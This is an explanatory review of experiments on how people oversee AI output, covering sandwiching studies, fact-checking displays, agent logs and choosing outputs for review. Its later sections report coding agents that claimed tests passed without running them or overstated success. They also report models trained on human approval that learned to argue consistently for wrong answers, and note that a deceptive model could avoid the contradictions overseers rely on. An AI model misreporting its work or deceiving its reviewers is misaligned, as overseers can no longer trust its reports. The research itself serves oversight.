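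The results come from eight people, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the other four in each group did with the model. Dropping them made sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also departed from the sandwiching design by showing participants the correct answers, which real overseers don't get. This seems to have taught them little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

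### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People may have reached 75% on the exam questions through good teamwork with the model, or they may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raised the second possibility in *Confirmation bias* after reanalysing Bowman's data.

Some arithmetic shows how far the duller explanation could go. Let *a* be a person's accuracy alone, *g* the accuracy of pure guessing and *m* the model's accuracy. If the person either knows an answer or guesses, the share of answers they know, *k*, and the accuracy they would reach by deferring on everything else are:

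$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}, \qquad \text{accuracy together} = k + (1 - k)\,m$$

People working alone scored 57.2% on the exam questions. Since guessing scores 25%, this implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the model on the other 57% and it was right on 57.2% of those, the combined score would be 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. The same calculation gives 72% for timed reading, but the observed score was 76.8%, so people may have gained something extra on that task, perhaps by checking quotations.

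The close match on the exam questions is partly luck. The formula assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the rest. It is probably less accurate on those, since some questions are hard for everybody. Still, people could have reached the published result without catching any model mistakes that they couldn't have caught alone.

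Recchia and colleagues found that participants did no better in longer conversations. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication the gap was wider, at 3.6 and 5.8. In the reading task, conversation length made no difference. If questioning the model exposed its errors, participants might have done better in longer conversations.

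This evidence is suggestive at best, because people presumably talk longer about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. Also, 4.5 messages is more than someone needs to ask for an answer and copy it down, so the participants did question the model, though how much they learned from doing so is uncertain.

The gain from such a strategy over the deference baseline is *k*(1 − *m*), the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, so the gain shrinks toward zero as the overseer knows less or the model improves. Both factors were large on Bowman's exam questions. When asked directly, the model was no more accurate than the people, so this half of the experiment barely qualified as sandwiching, which requires a model that knows more than its overseers.

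### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants' prior knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but could not look anything up. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

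People scored 55% on their own, barely above guessing. After talking to the model they scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers.

The overall score of 71% combines two opposite effects. Each person saw one question that the model had got wrong, which makes 192 chances to catch an error, and they ended up with the right answer on 72 of these, a hit rate of 37.5%. That score implies that they also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 correct answers, a false alarm rate of about 18%. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was therefore about 0.6, which is low, but above the zero of someone who can't tell errors from correct answers.

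Whether such oversight is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with accepting every answer, these people avoided 72 errors and introduced 103. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, they should have deferred to the AI. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as harmful, their oversight was worthwhile, leaving aside the time it took. For a consequential error, the ratio would normally be far higher.

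Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind all 72 catches. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, despite having got it wrong earlier, so the participant didn't catch an error. Another 12 involved slips, useless conversations, an answer the participant already knew or, in one case, a forbidden look at an outside source. In the remaining 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Counting only those 40, participants found about a fifth of the errors through questioning.

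#### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option. The idea came from older psychological research in which asking people to consider the opposite view made them less biased towards their own.

People who read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's 75%, but the study did not find a significant difference in improvement between the two groups. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. After the chat, their odds on it were on average about 2.9 times what they had been, compared with about 5 times for the others. They were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

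An overseer trying to catch consequential errors would want that result, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and each participant contributed only one such question. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. In other experiments, two AI systems debate the opposing answers.

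#### The bonus

Half of the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each person's way of questioning on 72 new questions, and would pay the bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, not for correct answers from the participant. Nobody qualified, although one participant with unusually long conversations came within a fraction of a point. Imitating those conversations probably helped because it made the model reason for longer. Because the bonus was so indirect, its lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence about whether a more direct reward would make overseers more careful.

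### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes with no outside source is a harsh test, so Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions in their second study. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions covered the same four subjects, with surgery as the medical one. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

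Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For example, one Lojban item depended on whether "klaku" or "krixa" was the better translation of "cry", and the list included a suggestion to look up both words.

People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. So 20 minutes of paid research got them to about the same accuracy as accepting the model's answer in a few seconds. The list may have failed because it was not very good. Specialists judged only about 40% of its questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

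More worryingly, people finished their research more confident in the model's answer than they had been after first reading it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true supporting statements, and someone who looks one up and finds it correct may take this as support for the wrong conclusion.

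The research had some value, since people's confidence in the model's answer rose more when it was right than when it was wrong. In the group without the list, the odds that people gave to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading the model's argument and finishing their research. But people also became more confident in wrong answers after checking them. A director who asks an assistant to "look into" an AI's recommendation for 20 minutes could therefore end up more confident in a bad recommendation.

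A small comparison group suggests that the bias comes from seeing the model's answer. Ten people did the same research without seeing it, and they also averaged 73%, but their scores were far more spread out. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer apparently pulled nearly everyone towards the model's own accuracy, which helped the weak researchers and held back the strong ones. A group of ten people who were not randomly assigned cannot establish this, but it would be cheap to test.

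Paying for correct answers did not visibly help either. The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 per correct answer, and those without the list scored 74%, the same as earlier freelancers without it. Having the list had been a significant disadvantage among the first 67 freelancers, and this disadvantage disappeared among the last 39. The instructions changed at the same time, so the bonus may not have been the reason.

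### Specifying instead of checking

Non-experts may be more useful earlier, when they tell the AI what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this on software in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Someone who can't program can now have an AI build a website from a plain-language description, but their description is likely to leave out most of what a professional would specify, and they can't inspect the code afterwards.

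Their system turns the description into a long series of small choices. It first divides the project into a tree of topics, with branches such as core functions, business rules and user experience design. At each topic it asks the user to select or rank a few options, and the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system then summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining topics. When it has covered the tree, it writes a requirements document for the AI that will build the site.

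Zhou and colleagues scored each document by the share of a hidden list of requirements that it met. Compared with free-form chat, the small choices raised the score from 50% to 67% with GPT-5, from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline claim of a 54% improvement is the relative gain for Gemini. Claude's score was only two points higher than that of Anthropic's own coding tool, which scored 60% without asking the user anything.

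These scores come from simulations in which one language model played the non-expert in all 37 test projects and another replaced the expert who scores the result. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against real interactions, but it had access to the full requirements, so it could always give a definite preference, which a real client often can't. The only human evidence comes from one non-expert who worked through ten projects with GPT-5. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but the study did not compare this method with ordinary chat.

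The experiment also differs from the earlier ones in testing whether the AI has understood what the user wants, on which the user is the authority. The insurer's director could use such a procedure to set conditions for the claims agents, such as the largest payment they may approve on their own, but it would not help the director notice that the agents had misread a policy. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as later questions build on it, and they do not intend the system for safety-critical work.

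### The wider record on people working with AI

Sandwiching experiments are few and small, but hundreds of studies have examined people working with AI, and the largest reviews of them address the same basic question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments used different scales, the review expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

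People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The most important factor was whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Three tasks in one of those experiments used the same design and interface, and two of them illustrate the contrast:

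| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel-review figures are very close to those in Recchia's first study, where people scored 55%, the model 75% and the two together 71%. A non-expert overseer is nearly always worse at the task than the AI, since the experiment or job pairs them with an AI that knows more. Bowman's result looks less like an exception given that his exam-takers did as well alone as the model did.

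The pattern has lasted into the era of chatbots. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The overall direction is less likely to be wrong, because it matches the earlier, conventional review.

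Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Without that score, a result can show that AI helps people but not whether people improved on the AI, so an organisation can't use most of this literature to find out whether its overseers are useful.

The averages also don't show whether oversight is worthwhile, because they combine speed, accuracy and quality across very different tasks and give a harmless error the same weight as a disastrous one.

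### How far the results carry over

The models in Bowman's and Recchia's experiments made honest mistakes, which people often caught because the models' answers contradicted each other. A model trying to deceive its overseer would avoid contradicting itself, and a model with a false but consistent belief would not contradict itself either. Recchia and colleagues make this point about their own participants' best strategy. Training can also unintentionally produce this consistency, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for human approval and it learned to argue consistently for wrong answers.

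In many experiments, researchers instruct the AI adviser to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who simply believes this adviser will be right 50% of the time, so almost any protocol looks good by comparison. Recchia and colleagues argue that the baseline should instead be believing an adviser that chooses which answer to argue for, because overseers will usually face a system that is mostly right. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten that baseline with a modern frontier model as the adviser.

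They also point out that overseers may be biased before any protocol begins. An AI safety reviewer assessing whether a model would sabotage its own tests already knows what the developer claims and can guess what the model would say. Hiding the AI's answer until reviewers have formed a view is possible in a quiz, but much harder when their job is to review a claim everybody has read.

The design also depends on experts, and on some questions no single expert knows enough. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) partly addresses this problem by using specialists who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. Suppose a question has four options and a specialist strikes out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the struck-out option about 10% of the time, so a tester can multiply that rate by three to estimate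 the AI's overall error rate without a full answer key. The method still requires specialists and leaves most individual errors unidentified.

Results also go out of date as models improve. An overseer who knows 10% of the answers and defers to the model on the rest adds 2.5 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, but only half a point if the model is right 95% of the time. Bowman's model dates from 2022 and Recchia's from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how people would do with a current system. Once a model matches the specialists in a field, sandwiching is no longer possible there, because it requires specialists who are more capable than the model.

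Researchers can keep running these experiments, however good models become, by limiting overseers' time. Anyone who reads a QuALITY story at leisure can answer most of the questions, so researchers can create a weak overseer by allowing five minutes and a reliable scorer by allowing an hour. This would suit the study of overseers who are short of time, but it would reveal less about those who still wouldn't understand the material after an hour, such as the juror presented with the facial-recognition match.

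So far, these methods have been used only in experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that AI systems now produce when doing research. Bowman's participants, by contrast, considered one question at a time, and someone else had already chosen the questions.

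## What to show the overseer: verdicts, evidence and activity logs

An oversight system can show the overseer more or less of an AI's work. A director, for example, could receive the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with reasons, the contract clauses behind it, or a log of every step an agent took. This choice affects how easy it is to agree with the AI, even though it doesn't change what the AI got right or wrong.

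A display that makes agreement easy helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of outputs the AI gets right, switching to such a display changes the overseer's accuracy by:

$$\Delta = p \times (\text{gain when the AI is right}) \;-\; (1-p) \times (\text{loss when the AI is wrong})$$

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a new display raises overseers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is right but lowers it by 40 points when the AI is wrong. Their average accuracy still rises by 7.5 points, although they now miss many more of the AI's errors.

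### Ten displays for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority view served as the answer key.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

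The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. The 475 online workers who checked the same sentences with web access but without the AI's help were right 75.1% of the time. They had been screened for general competence, but not for skill at checking facts. A majority vote among several workers was right 80.6% or 84.7% of the time (the paper gives both figures), still less often than the AI.

People were nonetheless better than the AI on the sentences it was least confident about. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to the workers. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

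The gain over the AI alone is about 30 sentences. The same figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in the confident group, which nobody reviewed. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could help people check these 280 sentences, even though it was worse at checking them than the people were. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 workers each, checked sentences, each with a different display. One group had no AI help. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the word-for-word quotations it had selected from web pages. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that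 it was not.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing write-ups | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

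The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper. The paper gives both 67.3% and 69.3% for the group without help, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts.

Quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of these sentences, too few to rule out a small harm.

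Adding the reasoning and the verdict produced over-reliance. Workers gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, and the net effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If following a wrong verdict is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, these workers did worse than those with no AI help. A verdict accompanied only by a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A bare verdict had no statistically significant effect on over-reliance, but the estimate was in the same direction, so this result doesn't establish that bare verdicts are safe.

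Quotations may do less harm because the AI can choose good ones and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A worker who sees only the quotations can still reach the right conclusion. The two opposing write-ups also avoided over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and many workers may have ignored them.

Workers were slower with every display than with no AI help, and the quotations slowed them considerably. An overseer with half an hour would therefore check fewer outputs, but would probably check them better.

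Paying for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among workers without AI help, those with this offer were more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong than those without it (67.1% against 61.4%). Workers who had the offer and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than workers with the same offer but no AI help.

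### When practice removes the benefit

The study's best result came from combining routing with quotations. In a further round, 264 workers checked 280 low-confidence sentences with the quotations beside them. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

This is two points higher than the 89.3% from routing without quotations, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement. The 89.3% came from the first round of workers, and the later round was open to people who had already taken part.

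A third wave of experiments compared the displays more fairly by testing them at the same time with the same pool of workers, who were now more experienced. Their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to a majority of unaided workers now gave 90.3%, and adding quotations gave 90.5%, so the benefit of quotations had practically vanished. On the low-confidence sentences, individual workers who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% of those who saw nothing from the AI.

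So the best display depends partly on how much practice the overseer has had. A claims manager who reviews 40 decisions a month may soon resemble the practised workers, and should perhaps see less of the AI's opinion over time. A director who considers one such plan a year will probably remain more like the beginners, whom the quotations helped.

### Explanations and source texts

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a similar pattern with a different task. In the study, 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

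| Shown beside each answer | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate and follow from the others, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who saw explanations caught about half as many errors as the other groups. They also worked fastest and rated the AI that produced the answers as more trustworthy.

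Sensitivity (*d′*) is between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The explanations seem to have made people much more reluctant to object, while barely changing how well they could tell errors from correct answers. The paragraphs had the opposite effect, since people who saw them rejected more correct answers than the group with the full article. When errors are consequential, rejecting too many correct answers is usually better than accepting too many wrong ones.

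The choice of display mattered mainly when the answers were lists or summaries. It had no clear effect on accuracy for simple facts, such as where a study took place. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that machines usually help when they gather information but create more risk when they also recommend a decision.

In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources and visible contradictions within an explanation made them rely less on the wrong answers. In the experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

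*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides the main counterexample. Its 208 participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. They could open two documents containing the evidence with one click. The AI was wrong half the time. Participants used its wrong verdicts 39% of the time when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36% when shown neither. These differences could easily be due to chance.

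Easy access to the evidence may have protected them. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. But every participant, including those in the group without explanations, saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, so the experiment tests whether adding an explanation to a verdict does harm, not whether people would do better without the verdict. Asking for more research is also easier than declaring the AI wrong, and participants asked for it on 27% of the AI's correct verdicts.

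Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Many also complained that the documents didn't name their sources, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A quotation should come with the name of its source, or readers will guess at its quality from features such as statistics.

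### Looking for mistakes in an agent's log

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces an answer, and any of them can go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, run for Microsoft Research, on whether people can find such mistakes. The agent in the studies operates a web browser and logs its steps with descriptions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents, so they probably had an advantage over most directors and jurors.

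#### Small errors in long logs

In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once and could step in to correct it. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended in a wrong result.

The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

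People found the logs long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the log only if something seemed odd. An estimated ticket price doesn't look odd, so people who check this way would rarely notice one.

#### Three shorter summaries

The second study replaced the log with three kinds of summary, though participants could still open the log. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

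| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. It mostly shows the plan, which can be sensible even when the agent has carried out one step badly.

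The specification made people check the result against what they had asked for. It also took longer, and several people found it hard to relate the list to what the agent had done. Each summary was paired with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between them.

#### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Each requirement now had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

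Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the difference came from two right answers they rejected when using the log.

People using the new interface did find the errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how well people think they have overseen an agent from whether they dealt with its defects. The new interface seems to have improved only how well people thought they had done.

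The ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the interface by hand from the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 54% to 74%, researchers would need more than 80 wrong answers per display, even if every judgment were independent. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably narrowed the gap between the displays. Other tests are no larger. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test with eight participants that measured how well they found information in a log, not whether they noticed mistakes.

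### The agent's own report

Overseers with no time to read a log usually read the agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

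The low share is not a fault in itself, since a summary has to leave things out, but the pattern of what reports include is more worrying. When agents departed from their announced plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than their actions. Some agents also reported results that nothing in the log supported. One reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

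Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 claims from cases in which an agent admitted a misreport after a user challenged it. The agent had overstated its success in 69% of these claims. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the finished work to the wrong place.

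An overseer who checked the tests in that case would have found that they were real and that they passed, but they didn't show that the agent had delivered the work. Both papers cover only programming, where logs are unusually complete. Agents that negotiate with repair firms may leave records that are harder to check.

Another AI can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave a model each report, the log and instructions based on the common kinds of misreporting. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

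### A one-page brief

These studies suggest what a single page for a director with half an hour should include. The evidence is much stronger for some items than for others, and nobody has tested the page as a whole.

| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown | Tested, small samples | Best of three summaries with 12 people. In the next study, people found errors faster but did not find more of them. |
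| Assumptions the AI made | Tested only together with requirements | Participants valued them, and some used them to find errors. |
| Quotations with links to their sources | Tested, larger samples | Helped beginners check single sentences, but not practised workers. |
| What the AI looked for and did not find | Inferred | Participants asked for it, but no study measured its separate effect. |
| Which results someone has checked, and how | Inferred | Agents' reports often claim success that the log does not support. |
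| No AI verdict beside the evidence | Tested for fact-checking, inferred for other work | Verdicts with reasoning caused over-reliance. |

On the insurer's page, one requirement might be that no agent can pay out more than €5,000 without a person's approval, and one assumption might be that the repair firms' agents describe damage honestly. The quotations would include the contract clause on liability for a repair firm's mistakes. Under "not found", the director might read that management looked for tests of the agents on disputed claims and found none.

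That last entry could matter most, because readers can easily miss a gap in a document full of evidence. In the Microsoft studies, one participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries sounded more confident than the participant thought justified. The entry also gives some protection against selective quotation. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, as it did in the DeepMind study, but not that the AI has quoted the passages that matter. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval learned to pick out favourable evidence.

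The status of each requirement needs the same care. If the agent that did the work also marks requirements as met, the page repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them more convincing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking every claimed result to the action that verified it and flagging claims that have no such action. On a director's page, "met" could then mean that somebody had run a test, and "reported by the agent" could label claims that nobody had tested.

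Leaving out the verdict will be harder in a boardroom than in an experiment, because management normally recommends a decision. The recommendation could go on a second page for directors to read after forming their own view. Experiments have tested asking people to answer before seeing a verdict, but not this arrangement of board papers.

An organisation could test its own page with a fairly simple experiment. It could write briefs for past decisions whose outcomes it knows, plant errors in some of them, and give half of the readers the brief and the other half the full report. Comparing the two groups' hit rates and false alarm rates would show whether the page helps people find errors or only makes them feel better informed.

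## Choosing which AI outputs a person reviews

A reviewer has time for only so many outputs, however good the display. Suppose the insurer's agents make 10,000 decisions a month, 1% of them wrong, and the claims manager can review 500. The manager will never see most of the 100 errors unless the company has a good way of choosing which 500 to send. Each routine decision sent for review leaves the manager less time for the others.

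### What a random check can find

The simplest method is to pick outputs at random. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *h* the reviewer's hit rate. The chance that a given output is wrong and the reviewer flags it is *eh*, so the chance that one check finds no error is 1 − *eh*. The chance that *n* checks in a row find none is (1 − *eh*)ⁿ, which gives:

$$P(\text{at least one error found}) = 1 - (1 - eh)^n$$

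If 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks 50, a reviewer who catches every error will find at least one 39% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will do so 26% of the time. A director who hears that someone checked 50 decisions and found nothing wrong has therefore learned little about whether the error rate is 1%.

By the same formula, a perfect reviewer needs about 300 clean checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding nothing in that many checks is about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The number needed is roughly 3/(*eh*), which comes to 500 for the reviewer with a 60% hit rate. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, even a perfect reviewer needs about 3,000.

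All of this assumes that the decisions are picked at random. The first 50 decisions on a Monday morning are not a random sample, and they may contain none of the storm claims that the agents get wrong.

Random checks are better at measuring errors than at stopping them. If a manager randomly reviews 5% of decisions and notices 60% of the errors in them, about 97 of every 100 errors still go through.

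### Sampling by cost or by confidence

The company could instead send the manager the largest claims, or the decisions the AI is least confident about. The table compares these rules using the earlier figures, in which 95 errors cost €1,000 each and five cost €100,000 each. It assumes that the 500 largest claims include the five costly errors and no other errors, and that the 500 decisions with the lowest AI confidence include 20 errors of average cost. The manager's hit rate is 60% under every rule.

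| How the company picks 500 of 10,000 decisions | Errors caught, on average | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | €18,000 |
| Largest claims | 3 | €300,000 |
| Lowest AI confidence | 12 | €71,000 |

Sampling by cost works best here because the manager can tell in advance from a claim's size how much an error could cost. It fails when the harm is spread out or hidden. If the agents misread an exclusion clause and refuse 2,000 claims of €200 each, customers lose €400,000, but none is large enough for the manager to review.

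In principle, the company should rank outputs by what a review of each would be worth:

$$\text{Value of a review} = p \times h \times L - \text{cost of the review}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong and *L* is the loss if someone accepts the error. With a 1% chance of error and a 60% hit rate, reviewing a decision that could lose €1,000 saves €6 on average, which may not cover the manager's time. If the possible loss is €100,000, the review saves €600.

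The difficulty is estimating *p*. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes a rule that uses a company's records. It sends a step to a person if the records contain few similar cases, if staff took many different next steps in those cases, or if a lot of money is at stake. Pal and Bhattacharya, who wrote the paper, tried the rule on a log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. But they scored their simulated agent as correct when it did what staff had done, so the test could not reveal staff's habitual mistakes.

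A reviewer who opens an agent's log also has to choose which steps to read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of the runs the log contained evidence against it before the failure. A reviewer with time for only part of a log may therefore do better to read the early decisions than the last few steps. Reviewers can't use the study to decide which runs to open, because every run in the sample had failed.

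### Confident errors

*Escalation* means sending an AI output or action to a person instead of accepting it automatically. Escalating when the AI's confidence is low is attractive because it requires no cost estimate or past records, but it works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

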